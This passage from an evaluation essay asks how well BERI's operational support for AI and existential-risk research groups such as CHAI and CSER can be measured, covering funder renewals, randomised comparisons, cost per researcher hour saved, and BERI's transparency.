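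Most of the renewals also depended on whether funders wanted to support the groups BERI served. A funder that wants CHAI to have more engineers will pay BERI again as long as BERI hires them competently, whether or not CHAI could have hired them itself a few months later. There are also few independent opinions, since Tallinn gave to BERI directly and provided most of the money BERI received through the Survival and Flourishing Fund up to 2021.

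One good argument for taking renewals more seriously is that BERI had planned since 2017 to share its private records with funders. A funder who had seen them could have had much better reasons for renewing than it published. But an outsider cannot tell whether the funders looked at the records, or whether BERI kept them all.

### What a better test would need

A fair test compares groups that BERI supported to similar groups that it did not. The applicants BERI turned down in its open calls were a natural comparison group, and BERI could have asked both accepted and rejected applicants a year later what they had accomplished. BERI presumably accepted the more promising applicants, who would have done better anyway, but it could have avoided this bias by choosing at random among the borderline cases.

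There were too few groups for a comparison between them to work well. BERI took on six new groups for trials in 2020, according to that year's review, and one lucky paper among six could outweigh any effect of faster purchasing. Comparing tasks would be easier. A lab with 40 small purchases a year could toss a coin to decide whether each went through the university or BERI, and record the days it waited and the minutes it spent. Within a year BERI would have a rough estimate of how much time it saved that lab. The researchers would find this irritating, and BERI had said in 2017 that it would add measures only if they did not take too much of its collaborators' time. A less demanding option would be to ask, with every request, what the person would do if BERI said no.

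The hours saved would then have to be compared with the cost. BERI spent about $2.3 million in 2021, according to the review published that December, but much of this paid for engineers and equipment that a group would have had to pay for anyway. The saved time mainly has to justify the cost of BERI's own staff and administration. If that is $250,000 a year and a researcher's hour is worth $50, BERI has to save 5,000 hours a year. With 14 groups, that is about seven hours a week for each, which is plausible for CHAI but a lot for a professor with two students. With 37 groups it is under three hours a week, so growth makes the cost easier to justify, as long as the service stays as good. This calculation leaves out projects that would not have happened without BERI, which may be the most valuable part of its work and are the hardest to put a dollar value on.

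BERI publishes its spending but not its number of projects, so readers can't calculate the cost per project. Its transparency page lists accounts, tax returns and annual reports, which BERI describes as "qualitative summaries" of its activities. The page lists no record of requests, refusals or researchers' hours saved, and no later survey. BERI had told Open Philanthropy that it would keep these measures off its website, so it did not break a promise. Of the measures it named in 2017, only researchers' satisfaction seems to have become public, through the survey. Even so, BERI could have published anonymous yearly totals of requests and refusals without embarrassing anyone.

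BERI set itself some public targets. Its annual reports for 2020 and 2021 ended with predictions about the following year, and in January 2024 it added a list of goals to strengthen its "commitment to transparency and accountability". Anyone can check such a list a year later, which is an advantage over a survey. But the predictions concerned BERI's own activities, and correctly predicting how many groups it would support would not show whether any of them needed the support. The results for 2024 are also hard to find. When BERI updated its list of donors in July 2025, the latest annual report on the same page was still the one for 2023.

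### Whether the research was worth speeding up

All these measures concern researchers' time, which matters only if their research matters. If a group's software mainly helps other people build more powerful AI, supporting the group could even do harm.

BERI replied in 2017 that it trusted its choice of collaborators. That was reasonable up to a point, since a charity with one or two administrators could not referee machine learning papers. But someone still had to judge whether a group's research was worth supporting. Open Philanthropy had done so itself when it paid BERI to help CHAI. When a group came through an open call and BERI paid from its general funds, BERI was responsible for that judgment, and it published little about how it chose.

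Informed people can also disagree about which groups BERI should support. The reviewer who liked BERI so much in 2020 had earlier been "quite harsh" on CSER, one of its three main partners, because much of CSER's work had seemed barely relevant, though it had improved by 2020. A donor who took the harsher view would have seen almost no value in the hours BERI saved CSER's staff at Cambridge, however satisfied they were. BERI partly allowed for this by letting donors restrict gifts to particular groups. But the reviewer guessed in 2021 that restrictions by small donors would change almost nothing, since BERI could move its unrestricted money to the other groups.
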